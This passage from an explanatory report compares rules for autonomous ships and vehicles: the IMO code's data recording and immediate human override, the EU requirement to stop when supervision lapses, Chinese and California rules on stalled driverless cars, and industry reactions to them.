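Under the code, a ship should also record enough data to reconstruct its operation, including its automated decisions. The data should be protected during an incident and kept for at least 30 days. A record like this, which NEAR's controllers did not have, helps the person who has to decide on a restart.

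For road vehicles, the authorities' powers mostly apply to whole fleets. In California, the emergency official decides how long an area stays closed, and the department can limit the size of a company's fleet or where, how fast or in what weather its vehicles drive. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, published for comment in August 2026, would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an automated driving system that poses a safety risk. Authorities can use such an order to keep a faulty fleet off the road after an incident, but not to decide whether a particular car that has stopped after an impact may move again.

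### Immediate override against coping alone

The IMO code calls for a ship that can manage without a human, but also for a human who can take over. A human master must always be responsible for the ship, and may be ashore only if no one is aboard. The override for the navigation system should be simple and independent of that system, and it should let a person take control "immediately". Operators should always be prepared to take over, but they should also have "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation first.

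These requirements are compatible if the ship stays in a safe fallback while the master works out what is happening. The master can then use the override at once, but does not have to act before understanding the scene. The requirements conflict when the ship has no safe way to wait, for example when it is about to hit something. The takeovers on inland vessels described earlier took more than 20 seconds, so an immediate override would not help in the last ten seconds before a collision, and the ship would have to avoid it by itself.

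An attacker could also take over an override that works from anywhere, so the code calls for authenticated commands and a separate way to cut off a compromised remote centre. Once the centre is cut off, the ship enters its fallback state or takes orders from another location. Obeying every override immediately would be dangerous if the centre were compromised, but a ship that rejects commands too readily could shut out its own master.

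The EU regulation, by contrast, requires that an autonomous machine not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. The natural reading seems to be that a dropped connection makes that function inactive, in which case the machine has to stop. Its control system must still perform the safety functions by itself, so stopping must not depend on the supervisor. A failed wireless connection must also not create a hazard.

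The reported Chinese clause requires nearly the opposite. The car must keep controlling itself without help, at least until it is out of the way. Both rules suit the machines they were written for, since a warehouse robot can usually stop where it is but a car on an elevated ring road can't. A manufacturer that applied the warehouse rule to cars on the ring road would reproduce the Wuhan stoppage.

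The CISA guidance relies more on people. It recommends keeping a human in the loop for safety decisions and warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand. That is good advice for a staffed control room, but at a pumping station with nobody on call, a human in the loop provides no protection until someone answers, so the guidance on failsafes matters more there.

### Criticism and industry reaction

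Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), written three weeks after the Wuhan stoppage, called Chinese regulation "fragmented, opaque, and often dictated at the municipal level". The national standard should reduce the fragmentation, but it does less about opacity such as Baidu's silence over the cause of the stoppage.

A commentator quoted in Global China EV's *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked* expects the standard to raise spending on backup systems, faster chips and safety documents, and the extra cost to fall as production grows. Some of that cost is hard to avoid, because a car that must leave the road without outside help needs steering, brakes, sensors and computing that keep working after whatever fault made it stop.

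ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reported that Aurora welcomed California's new rules, which open the state to driverless heavy trucks, while Waymo was still reviewing them. Companies had won several changes during the consultation. They no longer have to report every time a test driver switches off the automation. The department agreed that those reports gave little insight into safety, and now asks for reports of failures that stop the system from driving reliably. It also collects data on immobilised driverless vehicles.

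Another change affects how closely the state can examine a fallback before it approves a service. A company must describe its safety case, the argument that its vehicles are safe enough, and explain how its evidence supports that argument. It does not have to submit all the evidence, because the department thought it was too technical and there was too much of it. No single safety standard applies. The department can request more information after an incident. To find a fault like NEAR's missing command before the first incident, the department would have to ask the company what happened when it cut the connection and let the fallback run to its end.
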